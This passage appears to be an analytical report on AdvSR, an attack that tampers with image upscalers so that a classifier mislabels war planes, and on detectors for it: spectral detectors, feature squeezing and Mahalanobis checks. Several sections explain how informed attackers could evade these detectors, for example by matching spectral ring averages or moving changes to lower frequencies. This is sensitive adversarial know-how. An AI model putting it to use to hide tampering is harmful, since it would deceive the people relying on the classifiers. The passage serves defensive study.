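| 38 dB | 3.2 steps | 33.9 dB | 4.1 dB |

By the same calculation, AdvSR's changes in the five-class test would be roughly 5 steps per pixel for SRCNN, whose score fell by 0.6 dB, and about 6 for EDSR, whose score fell by 1.2 dB. Changes that size would lower a near-perfect copy of the original to 33 or 34 dB, but they lowered these scores only slightly. The estimate doesn't work for SwinIR, whose score went up. AdvSR's changes may have replaced some of SwinIR's ordinary errors instead of adding to them.

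An ordinary score of 27 dB is unusually low for these upscalers. On five standard test collections, EDSR and SwinIR score between 32 and 40 dB when they double a picture's size, according to *Progressive Multi-Scale Super-Resolution via Cascaded Bicubic Anchors and Inter-Scale Mutual Refinement* (2026). Part of the gap may come from how the scores were measured. *SwinFIR* (2022), which lists the same scores, notes that they cover only each pixel's brightness, not its colour. The team also used different pictures from the standard tests and shrank them differently. The low ordinary score made AdvSR's effects easier to hide than they would be where the upscaler normally scores 35 dB.

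Upscaling errors also hide an attack better in some parts of a picture than in others. Upscalers make most of their errors along edges and in fine texture, where the small picture has lost the most detail, and few in smooth areas such as open sky. A flaw on the edge of a wing could pass for an error by a clean upscaler, but speckle in the sky behind the plane would be harder to mistake for one. The team found artefacts in plain backgrounds as well as along edges.

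A user who has a clean copy of the same upscaler can filter out many of the ordinary errors that hide the attack by comparing the two enlargements with each other instead of with the original. Both copies will make many of the same errors, so much of the difference between their enlargements will come from the attack. The team scored its upscalers only against the originals and did not report this comparison.

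### Whether larger upscalers are easier to attack

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues say SwinIR was the easiest of the three to attack. They find this somewhat surprising, because one might expect a model with more capacity to be harder to attack. They suggest that richer internal features make the attack easier to encode.

Size alone doesn't support the idea that greater capacity helps the attacker. SRCNN has about 24,000 parameters, according to the survey *Deep Learning Empowered Super-Resolution* (2025). SwinIR has 11.8 million, and the full EDSR model for twofold upscaling has 40.7 million. If capacity helped, the attack should have worked best on EDSR, but EDSR had the lowest targeted success in both tests and lost the most PSNR. *Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution* (2017), which introduced EDSR, describes both a small baseline and the full model, and Duba-Sullivan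 and colleagues don't specify which they used. If they used the baseline, SwinIR was the largest of the three, but the much smaller SRCNN still misled the classifier more often than EDSR did.

The differences in success are also small. With five classes, the attack succeeded on 41 of 50 planes with SRCNN (82%), 40 with SwinIR (80%) and 34 with EDSR (68%). With so few planes and one reported training run for each upscaler, chance could account for SwinIR's gap with either of the others. SwinIR had a clearer advantage in picture quality with five classes, but with 20 classes it had the worst SSIM and LPIPS of the three.

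A narrower version of the team's idea may still be right. SRCNN can respond only to small patches, so it has few ways to alter a picture and may have to use a change that is visible everywhere. SwinIR can adjust its changes to the surrounding content, which gives it more chances to mislead the classifier with little damage to the picture. The team could test this by comparing large and small versions of the same design.

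### Why the attack weakened with 20 classes

The team suggests this may be because the classifier is more robust when it has more classes, or because the two parts of the loss are harder to balance when war planes make up a smaller share of the pictures.

Earlier experiments are evidence against the first explanation. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, trained nine classifiers on handwritten digits, with the number of digits increasing from two to ten, and attacked each with the same simple kind of noise. The more classes a classifier had, the more accuracy it lost, even when the total number of training pictures stayed fixed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend on three collections, including house numbers and small photographs. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), cutting the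 number of classes from ten to six made little difference, but cutting it to four or two made the classifier significantly more robust.

These experiments used at most ten classes and added noise directly to the picture. But their results are consistent with one another and with a more recent theoretical argument. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) argues that the usual kind of final layer becomes more susceptible to perturbations as classes are added. The Oak Ridge team retrained only the final layer, so its five-class and 20-class classifiers share all their earlier layers. Nothing suggests that the 20-class version was harder to mislead in general. Even with clean upscalers, it misclassified 10% to 12% of war planes, compared with 4% for the five-class version.

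In *Human-Producible Adversarial Examples* (2023), targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, proved much harder than untargeted ones, and a picture meant to be labeled "tarantula" could end up as "barn spider". Similarly, when the classifier has 19 kinds of vehicle to choose from, an attack meant to turn "war plane" into "tractor trailer" may produce some similar class instead. In the five-class test, however, the classifier's mistakes went to "tractor trailer" even without the attack; it misread two planes with the clean upscalers and gave both that label. This could explain why the errors scattered, but not why there were fewer of them, since untargeted success also fell, from 80% to 60% for SwinIR and by half or more for the other two upscalers.

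The explanation about balance is more promising, though it covers two separate problems. The first is in the classification part of the loss. War planes make up a fifth of the pictures with five classes and a twentieth with 20. Suppose a change to the upscaler would lower the loss on each plane by 2 but raise it by 0.2 on every other picture. With five classes, the planes lower the average loss by 0.4 and the other pictures raise it by 0.16, so training favors the change. With 20 classes, the planes lower it by 0.1 and the other pictures raise it by 0.19, so training works against the change. As the number of classes grows, an attack that can't work without slightly disturbing the other classes becomes more likely to raise the average loss.

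The other problem is the weight on fidelity. The team divided r by four for the 20-class test to make up for the smaller share of planes. Planes still make up a twentieth of the classification part, so this doesn't address the first problem. It may also have overcorrected, because λ depends on the starting value of the classification part, which already shrinks as the share of planes falls.

Suppose, for example, that the classifier initially gives a war plane a 0.1% probability of being a tractor trailer, which adds 6.9 to the loss, and that other pictures add 0.1 each with five classes and 0.3 each with 20. The average loss is then about 1.5 with five classes and 0.6 with 20, so λ would fall by more than half with no change to r. Dividing r by four as well reduces λ to about a ninth of its five-class value, although the planes' share falls only to a quarter of what it was. The real losses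 will differ from these invented figures, but the direction should hold and would help explain the poor pictures. Some of the visible damage may come from the team's choice of weight rather than the number of classes.

Neither problem fits all the evidence. If the other classes had more influence on the training, their accuracy should have held up better with 20 classes, but it fell further. The earlier Oak Ridge attack, which used SwinIR with 43 classes, is also hard to explain. War planes had an even smaller share, and fidelity had much more weight, yet the classifier misread 64% or 90% of the planes, depending on the saved version, and labelled 28% or 36% as trucks. For the 20-class SwinIR, the figures were 60% and 26%. The losses and training runs differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that more classes need not weaken the attack. The team's claim that its later refinement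 works with more classes also supports this.

### One classifier, one pair of classes and no defences

All of these results come from attacks on YOLOv11, whose parameters the attacker knew during training. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues did not test whether the tampered upscalers would mislead other classifiers. The loss gives some reason to doubt that they would, because its perceptual term keeps the enlargement close to the original in VGG's internal responses, while its classification term pushes YOLO towards a different label. A change that succeeds at both affects YOLO strongly and VGG only a little. If other classifiers respond more like VGG, they might still label the image a war plane, and a user could expose the attack by running a second classifier and checking whether the two labels differ.

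The team also tried only one source class and one target class. It chose war planes and tractor trailers because they look so different, which makes the five-class result more impressive. Similar classes might be easier to confuse, and the errors would be harder for a person to notice, since mistaking one kind of lorry for another looks like an ordinary error.

The team did not test any defences either, but suggests trying further training on clean pictures. Such training failed to remove the backdoor from Jiang and colleagues' noise-removing networks, but it had little to correct there because clean pictures don't contain the trigger. AdvSR alters ordinary pictures, so further training would treat its changes as errors wherever they move the enlargement away from the original, and might gradually remove them. This should work best on the upscalers whose pictures the attack visibly damaged.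 The five-class SwinIR already matches the originals as closely as its clean counterpart does, at least by PSNR and SSIM, so clean training might leave much of its attack in place.

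## Detecting a tampered upscaler from the fine detail in its images

In September 2026, Reid and colleagues published an automatic detector for AdvSR, their own team's attack. It measures how much coarse and fine detail an enlarged picture contains to predict whether a clean or a tampered upscaler produced it. The user needs only that picture, with no original, no labels and, unlike with many other detectors, no access to the classifier.

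### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance in an image. In an image 256 pixels wide, stripes that brighten and darken once across the whole width have a low frequency. Columns that alternate between light and dark at every pixel complete 128 cycles, the most an image of this width can hold. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies carry sharp edges, texture and speckle.

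Any image is the sum of striped patterns like these, with different spacings, directions, strengths and positions. A calculation called the Fourier transform finds these patterns and gives each one a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is the position of its stripes. The full set of patterns is the image's spectrum. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) shows that most of the strength in natural images lies in the low frequencies.

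An upscaler has to generate most of the high frequencies in its output. An image 128 pixels square holds at most 64 cycles in each direction, while an enlargement to 256 pixels square can hold 128 cycles. The original image's range covers only a quarter of the larger spectrum, and the upscaler fills in the rest. The detector therefore has to distinguish the detail that a clean upscaler would add from the detail that serves an attack.

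Fine detail is also a good place to hide an attack, because classifiers can use detail that people barely see. Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs filtered to keep only the high frequencies. People could make out almost nothing in these pictures, but the classifiers labelled more than half correctly.

### From a picture to 256 numbers

The detector first reduces the enlarged picture to a brightness image and computes its Fourier spectrum. It then squares each magnitude to get the pattern's power, sorts the patterns into 256 rings from coarse to fine, and averages the power in each ring:

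PSD(k) = (1 / nₖ) Σ |X(u, v)|²

PSD stands for power spectral density. X(u, v) is the Fourier coefficient of the pattern with u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it, and the sum covers the nₖ patterns in ring k. Patterns in one ring have nearly the same spacing but run in different directions. A picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 coefficients, and averaging them within each ring discards a great deal of information, including everything about direction and position.

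The 256 averages go to XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the power in ring 250 is above a certain value. Training adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Reid and colleagues trained the model on enlargements labelled "clean" or "adversarial" according to the upscaler that made them.

Power in the finest rings can reveal a change that barely affects PSNR. Suppose the finest detail in a clean enlargement typically measures 1 brightness step, and an attack adds an unrelated fine pattern of 2 steps. Power is proportional to the square of the brightness variation, so it rises from 1 to 1 + 4 = 5. If the upscaler's PSNR against the original is normally 27 dB, the same pattern lowers it by only 0.13 dB.

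### Accuracy on familiar upscalers

The team tested the detector on SRCNN, EDSR and SwinIR, the three upscalers from its earlier AdvSR study, using pictures from five classes. For comparison, it trained two older detectors from *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) on the same enlarged images. InputMFS uses the magnitude of every pattern in the image, and InputPFS uses the phases. Each classifies an image using a weighted sum of these values, with learned weights.

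These are the shares of pictures that each detector judged correctly when the team trained and tested it on the same type of upscaler:

| Upscaler | New detector | InputMFS | InputPFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 84.5% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| EDSR | 97.0% | 88.6% | 48.5% |
| SwinIR | 96.2% | 91.7% | 52.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the phase detector was useless here. It did no better in 2021, when Harder and colleagues tested both detectors on small photographs with noise added directly. In that study, the magnitude detector was 94% to 98% accurate against three common attacks, but only 59% and 55% accurate against two that search for the smallest change that alters the label. High accuracy against one attack therefore does little to guarantee high accuracy against a subtler one.

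InputMFS beat the new detector on SRCNN. InputMFS keeps each pattern's direction and treats the three colour channels separately, and some of SRCNN's changes may show up only in that extra information.

The detector can use any enlarged picture, not just one of a war plane, because AdvSR leaves traces in pictures of every class. A BadSR upscaler, which needs a trigger, would probably be much harder to catch this way.

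The figures in the table may also overstate how useful the detector is in practice. The team used different pictures for training and testing, but apparently the same clean and tampered upscalers. If so, an accuracy of 97% on EDSR would mean that the detector recognises new pictures from a tampered upscaler it was trained on, while a user needs it to recognise pictures from one it was not trained on.

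### An upscaler type missing from the training

In a harder test that came closer to that situation, Reid and colleagues trained the detector on two types of upscaler and tested it on the third. The table also gives the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen tampered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

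| Type left out | New detector: accuracy | New detector: AUC | InputMFS: accuracy | InputMFS: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN | 50.0% | 0.564 | 57.6% | 0.649 |
| EDSR | 96.6% | 0.999 | 72.3% | 0.788 |
| SwinIR | 86.4% | 0.936 | 76.9% | 0.844 |

The new detector caught the tampered EDSR about as well as if it had trained on EDSR, and it did fairly well on SwinIR. With SRCNN it labelled every picture clean, whether tampered or not, so its accuracy was 50%.

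The average spectra explain most of this. The attack greatly increased the power at the highest frequencies in EDSR and SwinIR, but lowered it at most of those frequencies in SRCNN. A detector trained only on EDSR and SwinIR learns to treat unusually strong fine detail as a sign of tampering, but SRCNN's tampered images have less fine detail than its clean ones.

Reid and colleagues computed Shapley values to check which rings the detector relied on. These values estimate how far each ring's power pushed a verdict towards "adversarial" or "clean". The finest rings mattered most for EDSR and SwinIR, while the influential rings for SRCNN were spread over a much wider range.

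Adding SRCNN to the training largely solved the problem. A single detector trained on all three types correctly classified 85.6% of SRCNN images, 98.5% of EDSR images and 96.2% of SwinIR images. InputMFS did less well with the mixture, and its accuracy on EDSR fell from 88.6% to 81.8%. This may be because it gives each value a single weight, so it can count either high or low power at a given frequency as evidence of tampering, whereas decision trees can count both.

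Knowing which frequencies an attack changes would help in building a detector for unfamiliar upscalers. Reid and colleagues contrast AdvSR with older attacks, which they say mostly affect medium frequencies, and suggest that a detector should cover the whole range. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the contrast is weak. They cite Yin and colleagues, who found that noise made against an ordinary classifier was spread evenly over all frequencies. The noise shifted towards low frequencies when it was made against a classifier trained to resist it.

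The other evidence comes from Harder and colleagues, who divided the spectra of pictures 32 pixels wide into four bands, numbered from 0 to 32. For one attack, the two middle bands gave AUCs of 0.98 or more, while the first and last gave 0.54 and 0.59. A picture of that width holds at most 16 cycles in each direction, so the band numbers can't be counts of cycles. The Fourier transform normally lists its 32 entries from coarse to fine and then back to coarse. If the team divided this list in order, the middle bands contained the finest detail, and the older attacks resemble AdvSR on EDSR and SwinIR more than either team supposed.

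### Judging several pictures from one upscaler

The published results are for one picture at a time, but a user normally has many pictures from the same upscaler. Suppose the detector judges an odd number of them and the majority decides. If each verdict has an 86% chance of being right, roughly the accuracy on SwinIR when the detector had not trained on it, and the errors are independent, the chance of catching a tampered upscaler grows quickly:

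| Pictures judged | Each verdict right 86% of the time | Every tampered picture missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 0% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 0% |
| 11 | 99.8% | 0% |

In the SRCNN case, shown in the last column, eleven wrong verdicts produce a wrong majority, and a thousand wrong verdicts would do the same. Using the detector's suspicion scores instead of votes would not help much either, because their AUC of 0.564 means they barely separate tampered pictures from clean ones.

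An accuracy of 86% can also combine two very different error rates. If half the test pictures were clean, the published scores imply that the detector caught about 75% of the tampered SwinIR pictures and flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At those rates, raising the alarm when a majority of 11 pictures look tampered would catch a tampered upscaler 97% of the time. Raising it when at least three look tampered would be better, catching the upscaler more than 99.9% of the time with a false alarm for about one clean upscaler in 1,000.

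Voting also reduces false alarms. For SRCNN, the detector trained on all three types caught about 84% of tampered pictures and wrongly flagged about 13% of clean ones. If a website hosted 1,000 SRCNN upscalers, ten of them tampered, and tested each with one picture, it would catch about eight of the ten but also wrongly flag about 130 clean ones. If it tested each with 11 pictures and went by the majority result, it would probably catch all ten and wrongly flag one or two clean ones.

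All these figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely for pictures from one upscaler. Dietrich and List examine the same problem in juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In the classical model, jurors vote independently and each is right more often than not, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List argue that this requires the jurors' votes to be related only through the truth about the defendant. Real jurors hear the same evidence, and if it is misleading, adding more jurors will not correct the error.

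An upscaler uses the same weights for every picture, so if a particular tampered SwinIR added little power at the highest frequencies, most of its pictures would look clean, and testing more of them would only reinforce the wrong verdict. Using varied pictures removes errors caused by unusual scenes, such as a gravel road with a lot of natural fine detail, but not errors caused by an unusual upscaler. To estimate how often an unusual upscaler causes errors, the team would have to test many separately trained upscalers, both clean and tampered.

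### The refined attack

The attack had changed by the time the team tested its detector. The refined version accepts input images of any size. Reid and colleagues also report that it is less perceptible and works with more classes, which would address the weaknesses of the earlier 20-class attack.

The detector paper gives no attack success rates, picture-quality scores or viewer judgements to support these claims. For the refinement, it cites another Oak Ridge report, *Detecting refined adversarial attacks in super-resolution models*, dated October 2026. It is therefore unclear how well hidden the attack was in the pictures the detector caught. Detection is much less useful if a viewer would notice the attack anyway. The detector's test also used only five classes, the setting in which the earlier attack was already hardest to see.

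The spectra show that the refined attack on EDSR and SwinIR puts most of its changes into the finest detail, where people's eyes are least sensitive to faint patterns. This could make it less visible than the 2025 attack, which discoloured a whole plane. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues had planned to control the attack's spatial frequencies, a plan also found in the 2025 report. The September paper does not mention whether the refined version does so. If it does, that control may hide the attack from viewers but also help the detector find it.

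### What the detector needs, and how an attacker might avoid it

The detector needs examples of tampering to work, and the SRCNN result shows that these should include some from the type of upscaler under suspicion. The AdvSR loss is public, so a defender can train tampered upscalers, as the Oak Ridge team did, instead of waiting to collect examples from real attacks.

The defender also needs clean upscalers of the same type. A user who has a trustworthy clean copy could install it, so the detector is probably more useful to a website that distributes upscalers or a laboratory that inspects them for others.

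A detector that associates strong fine detail with tampering might wrongly flag a clean GAN-trained upscaler such as ESRGAN, whose training rewards sharp texture, or a clean diffusion model. The three types of upscaler in the test included neither. The detector might also miss a tampered picture that someone has compressed before the check, because JPEG compression removes fine detail. The team reports no tests on compressed pictures.

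It also did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could add a term to AdvSR's loss that penalises any difference between the tampered upscaler's 256 ring averages and those of a clean one. Many different pictures share the same 256 averages, so the attacker would still have a lot of freedom. They could change the phases, shift power between patterns in the same ring, or alter colours without changing brightness, and the detector would not register any of these changes. Harder and colleagues had also left open whether their methods would work against such attackers.

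The attack would also be possible without changing the finest rings. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers are sensitive to added patterns at all but the lowest frequencies, and they expect an attacker who searched for errors at low frequencies to find them easily. But people generally see coarser patterns more easily, so an attacker who moves the changes to lower frequencies to get past the detector may make them visible to the user again. Measuring that trade-off would require a test that includes both the detector and human viewers.

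## Checking whether the classifier's answer survives a simpler image

Feature squeezing, a check from 2017, relies entirely on the classifier, whereas the Oak Ridge detector examines only an image's frequencies. The user simplifies the image slightly and checks whether the classifier still gives much the same answer. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) counts this method among the best-established ways to detect adversarial noise.

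### Two answers for one image

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) observed in *Feature Squeezing* that a digital image holds far more detail than anyone needs to recognise what it shows. Each pixel can have any of about 16.8 million colours, which gives an attacker plenty of room to add faint noise. They removed some of this detail by rounding brightness values, for example from 256 levels to 32, and by light smoothing, such as replacing each pixel with the median of a small block.

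With 32 levels, neighbouring levels are about 8 brightness steps apart. Noise of 3 steps leaves nearly two thirds of the pixel values at the same level as without the noise. The others jump by a whole level, but the resulting pattern is no longer exactly the one the attacker calculated.

The classifier gives a probability for every class, first for the original image and then for the simplified copy. The check adds up the differences:

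distance = Σ |p(c) − q(c)|,

where p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of class c before and after simplification. The distance is 0 if the answers are identical and 2 if the classifier is certain of a different class each time. Suppose it gives an image a probability of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.10 for "plane", but gives the smoothed copy 0.15 and 0.85. The distance is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5. A user who makes several simplified copies takes the largest distance.

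The alarm threshold is set using only clean images. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded, which was 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet, so the invented example would raise an alarm on either. A label can change without raising an alarm. If "truck" falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and "plane" rises by the same amount, the distance is only 0.2. The check has to allow such changes because smoothing also makes the classifier mislabel some clean images. On CIFAR-10, one kind of smoothing lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

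The team tested the check on up to 11 attacks, none of which took it into account. The detection rates cover only attacks that succeeded in fooling the classifier:

| Images | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages combine very different detection rates. On CIFAR-10 the check caught every image from several of the most refined attacks, but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that calculates its noise in a single step. Xu and colleagues suspect that the check missed most of these images because the attack changes them more than light smoothing can undo. The noise was still only about 4 brightness steps, so a person might well have missed it too.

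### Why high confidence is no reassurance

A simpler check would be to distrust any label that the classifier gives with low confidence. This works poorly because, in Xu and colleagues' tests, the classifier's average confidence was usually higher on attacked images than on clean ones. On ImageNet, it was 75% on clean images and higher for eight of the nine attacks, reaching 99.7% for one of them. On CIFAR-10, it was 92% on clean images and higher for seven of the 11 attacks.

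The team set its attacks to produce confident errors, because a user could easily reject low-confidence ones. A confidence check therefore constrains the attacker, but most of the attacks could pass it. One attack that changes only a small share of the pixels could not, and its wrong labels on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of about 40%.

Confidence is misleading because the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes it knows. They measure how much better one class fits than the others, even if none fits well. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that a classifier can be highly confident about an image unlike anything in its training. The confident errors caused by the refined AdvSR attack fit this pattern.

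### Reading the classifier's activations

Other detectors compare the classifier's internal responses to an image, also called activations, with its responses to known clean images.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly an image gains neighbours as the search widens. For points spread over a flat sheet, doubling the search radius gives four times as many neighbours. For points that fill a solid block, it gives eight times as many. The growth reveals the local dimension:

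dimension = ln(N₂ / N₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neighbours within radii r₁ and r₂. This gives 2 for the sheet and 3 for the block. Ma and colleagues argue that clean images lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions, while adversarial noise, which can change every pixel, pushes an image off its surface into the space around it. Its neighbours then lie in more directions and the estimate rises. The attacked images in their tests did score higher, especially in the classifier's deeper layers.

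Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an image's activations with the average for each class and takes normal variation into account. If an activation usually varies by about 2 around its class average, a deviation of 6 is suspicious. If it usually varies by 6, the same deviation is ordinary. For all activations together, the squared distance is

(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where f holds the image's activations, μ holds the averages for the nearest class, and Σ records how much the activations vary, separately and together. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this detector caught 95.8% of the images from one strong attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.9% for local intrinsic dimensionality.

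An attacker may produce images that a detector cannot recognise even without trying to evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the dimension estimate was ineffective when the attacker had calculated the noise on a different model, as attackers without access to the victim's classifier must do.

### Attackers who know about the detector

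Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. None withstood an attacker who knew how it worked, and six were much less effective than their developers believed even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could evade all ten with noise they judged imperceptible.

Feature squeezing and the two activation-based detectors above were not among the ten. But the 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports that a stronger attack broke feature squeezing in 2018.

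Xu and colleagues had tried an informed attacker themselves, though only on handwritten digits. When the attacker could change pixels by any amount and would accept any wrong label, 68% of attempts succeeded, but many of the resulting digits were unrecognisable or obviously suspicious. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is already about 77 brightness steps, only 1% succeeded, so the attacker could rarely get past the check without making changes that people would notice.

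That result would be valuable if it held for photographs, but Carlini and Wagner give a reason to doubt that it does. Several of the detectors they tested forced an attacker to make larger changes to digits, but most of these had much less effect on CIFAR-10 photographs. Digits are mostly plain black and white, so noise on them is easy to remove and to see.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

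Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to noise of a given size can be used to build a classifier robust to noise half that size. Detection is therefore closer in difficulty to correct classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to reject a suspicious image and needn't work out what it shows.

A system is "robust" here if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within the noise budget, either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Suppose a system is robust up to 8/255, and someone receives an image with noise of at most 4/255. If the system accepts the image, its label is correct. If it raises an alarm, the person searches all images within 4/255 of the one received until the system accepts one, and uses the label it gives that image.

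The search must succeed, because the system accepts the clean original, which is within 4/255 of the received image. The person may find some other image first, but that image is also within 4/255 of the received one, so it is within 8/255 of the original. The system correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of the original.

The proof works only for distance measures under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A limit on the change in each pixel qualifies, but the size of a sticker placed on an object does not. The resulting classifier also tolerates only half as much noise as the detector, and for a neural network the search would take impractically long. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector, but anyone who claims to have one is also claiming that a very robust, though very slow, classifier exists.

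How surprising that would be depends on whether more computing time could make up for the weaknesses of current classifiers. Tramèr thinks it probably could not, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does, but leaves the question open.

He then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The Mahalanobis results implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with noise of 10/255, while the best known classifier reached 59%. The feature squeezing results on ImageNet implied at least 67%, compared with 54% for the best known classifier.

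The comparison is somewhat harsh on these two teams, because Tramèr treated success against a fixed set of attacks as a claim about all possible attacks, whereas Xu and colleagues had written that robustness to informed attackers needed further study. The comparison is still a good reason not to read their detection rates as a guarantee.

### Five hundred false alarms for one attack

Most alarms may be false even when the attacker ignores the detector. Suppose a user checks 10,000 images, one of which an attacker has altered, and the false-alarm rate is 5%. The detector will flag about 500 of the 9,999 clean images and at most the altered one. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%, or 500 times lower, for half of the alarms to be genuine.

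The 500 false alarms may be tolerable if someone can review them. A reviewer only needs to notice that the label is wrong, not see the noise, and at five seconds per image, the review would take about 42 minutes. That might be acceptable for a security analyst with 10,000 images a day. At the same rate, a service that labels 100 million images a day would have 5 million false alarms, too many to review.

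Laboratory tests tend to hide this problem because they include so many attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) used equal numbers of clean and attacked images and aimed for a 2% false-alarm rate. In a balanced test of 10,000 images, that rate produces 100 false alarms and up to 5,000 true ones. If only one of the 10,000 images is attacked, it produces 200 false alarms and at most one true one. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches at a 1% false-alarm rate, but even that rate would produce 100 false alarms in the second case.

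A tampered upscaler affects more than one image, but perhaps too few to noticeably raise a detector's total number of alarms. In the earlier example, the five-class SwinIR caused the classifier to mislabel about eight of the ten war planes in 10,000 images. If a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate caught all eight, the total would rise from about 500 alarms to 508, but chance alone typically moves it by about 22 in either direction. Eight alarms on ten images known to show war planes would stand out, but a user who knows which images show war planes can count the wrong labels instead, as in the per-class accuracy check.

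### Where detection stands in 2026

The older detectors remain in use as standards of comparison, and they are not always easy to beat. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) found that its own method did worse than the Mahalanobis detector in harder tests. In October 2026, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, reran feature squeezing and the Mahalanobis detector against 13 attacks on CIFAR-10. These are the shares of images, clean and attacked, that each judged correctly for six of the attacks:

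| Attack | Feature squeezing | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Square (found by trial and error) | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Projected gradient descent | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| One pattern for every image | 53.7% | 66.4% |
| Frequency-based noise | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| Blur | 51.7% | 49.8% |

A score near 50% is probably no better than guessing. Feature squeezing's poor result on blur is expected, since smoothing an already blurred image changes little. Neither detector is reliable across the whole range of attacks, and a user can't know in advance which attack to expect.

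Newer detectors do better on standard attacks. *GradID* (2025), which also estimates dimension, caught at least 92.7% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 85.4% on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) caught at least 98.8% on ImageNet, but at the largest noise budget they could only keep the false alarm rate below 55%.

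Informed attackers are still the harder test. In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, aimed a separate attack at each of several detectors, with a noise budget of 8/255. They also introduced a detector of their own, a second copy of the classifier that they trained on attacks against it. It raises an alarm when it gives too low a probability to the first classifier's label. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the detectors caught these shares of the attacks:

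| Detector | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Mahalanobis, simplified | 0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Second classifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

The first two detectors did far worse than flagging 5% of images at random, which would catch 5% of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector rated the attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one more than 99% of the time. The second classifier did better but still missed more than half the attacks. Against another type of attack, which limits the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel, it caught less than 3% on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but 62% on STL-10.

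Kaul and colleagues report much better results for their own detector, which stayed 84% to 90% accurate against informed attackers. The detector rounds pixel values according to a secret key and checks whether the image's neighbours after rounding are consistent with its neighbours in the classifier's activations. Their attacker knew the method but not the key, whereas Vashagh and Razavi-Far's attacker knew everything about the detector. Keeping part of a defence secret can help until attackers learn the secret, but they can sometimes plan for what they don't know. When Xu and colleagues randomised the rounding of their digits, an informed attacker's success fell from 68% to 17%. It rose again to about 47% once the attacker allowed for the randomness, but this made the changes even more visible.

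### Images from a tampered upscaler

Neither Kaul and colleagues nor Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested an attack that used a tampered upscaler. The Oak Ridge team compared its own detector with two others that also use image frequencies, not with feature squeezing or detectors that read activations. It is therefore uncertain how well these checks would work on AdvSR's images.

Feature squeezing has some chance of catching images altered by a tampered upscaler. The refined attack on EDSR and SwinIR puts most of its changes into the finest detail, which smoothing removes, so the label of a smoothed image might return from "trailer truck" to "war plane". But a tampered upscaler has to mislead the classifier on pictures the upscaler has never processed, and changes that work so widely may also survive smoothing. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, the closest comparison is probably the attack that adds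 one pattern to every image, and feature squeezing did little better than guessing on it.

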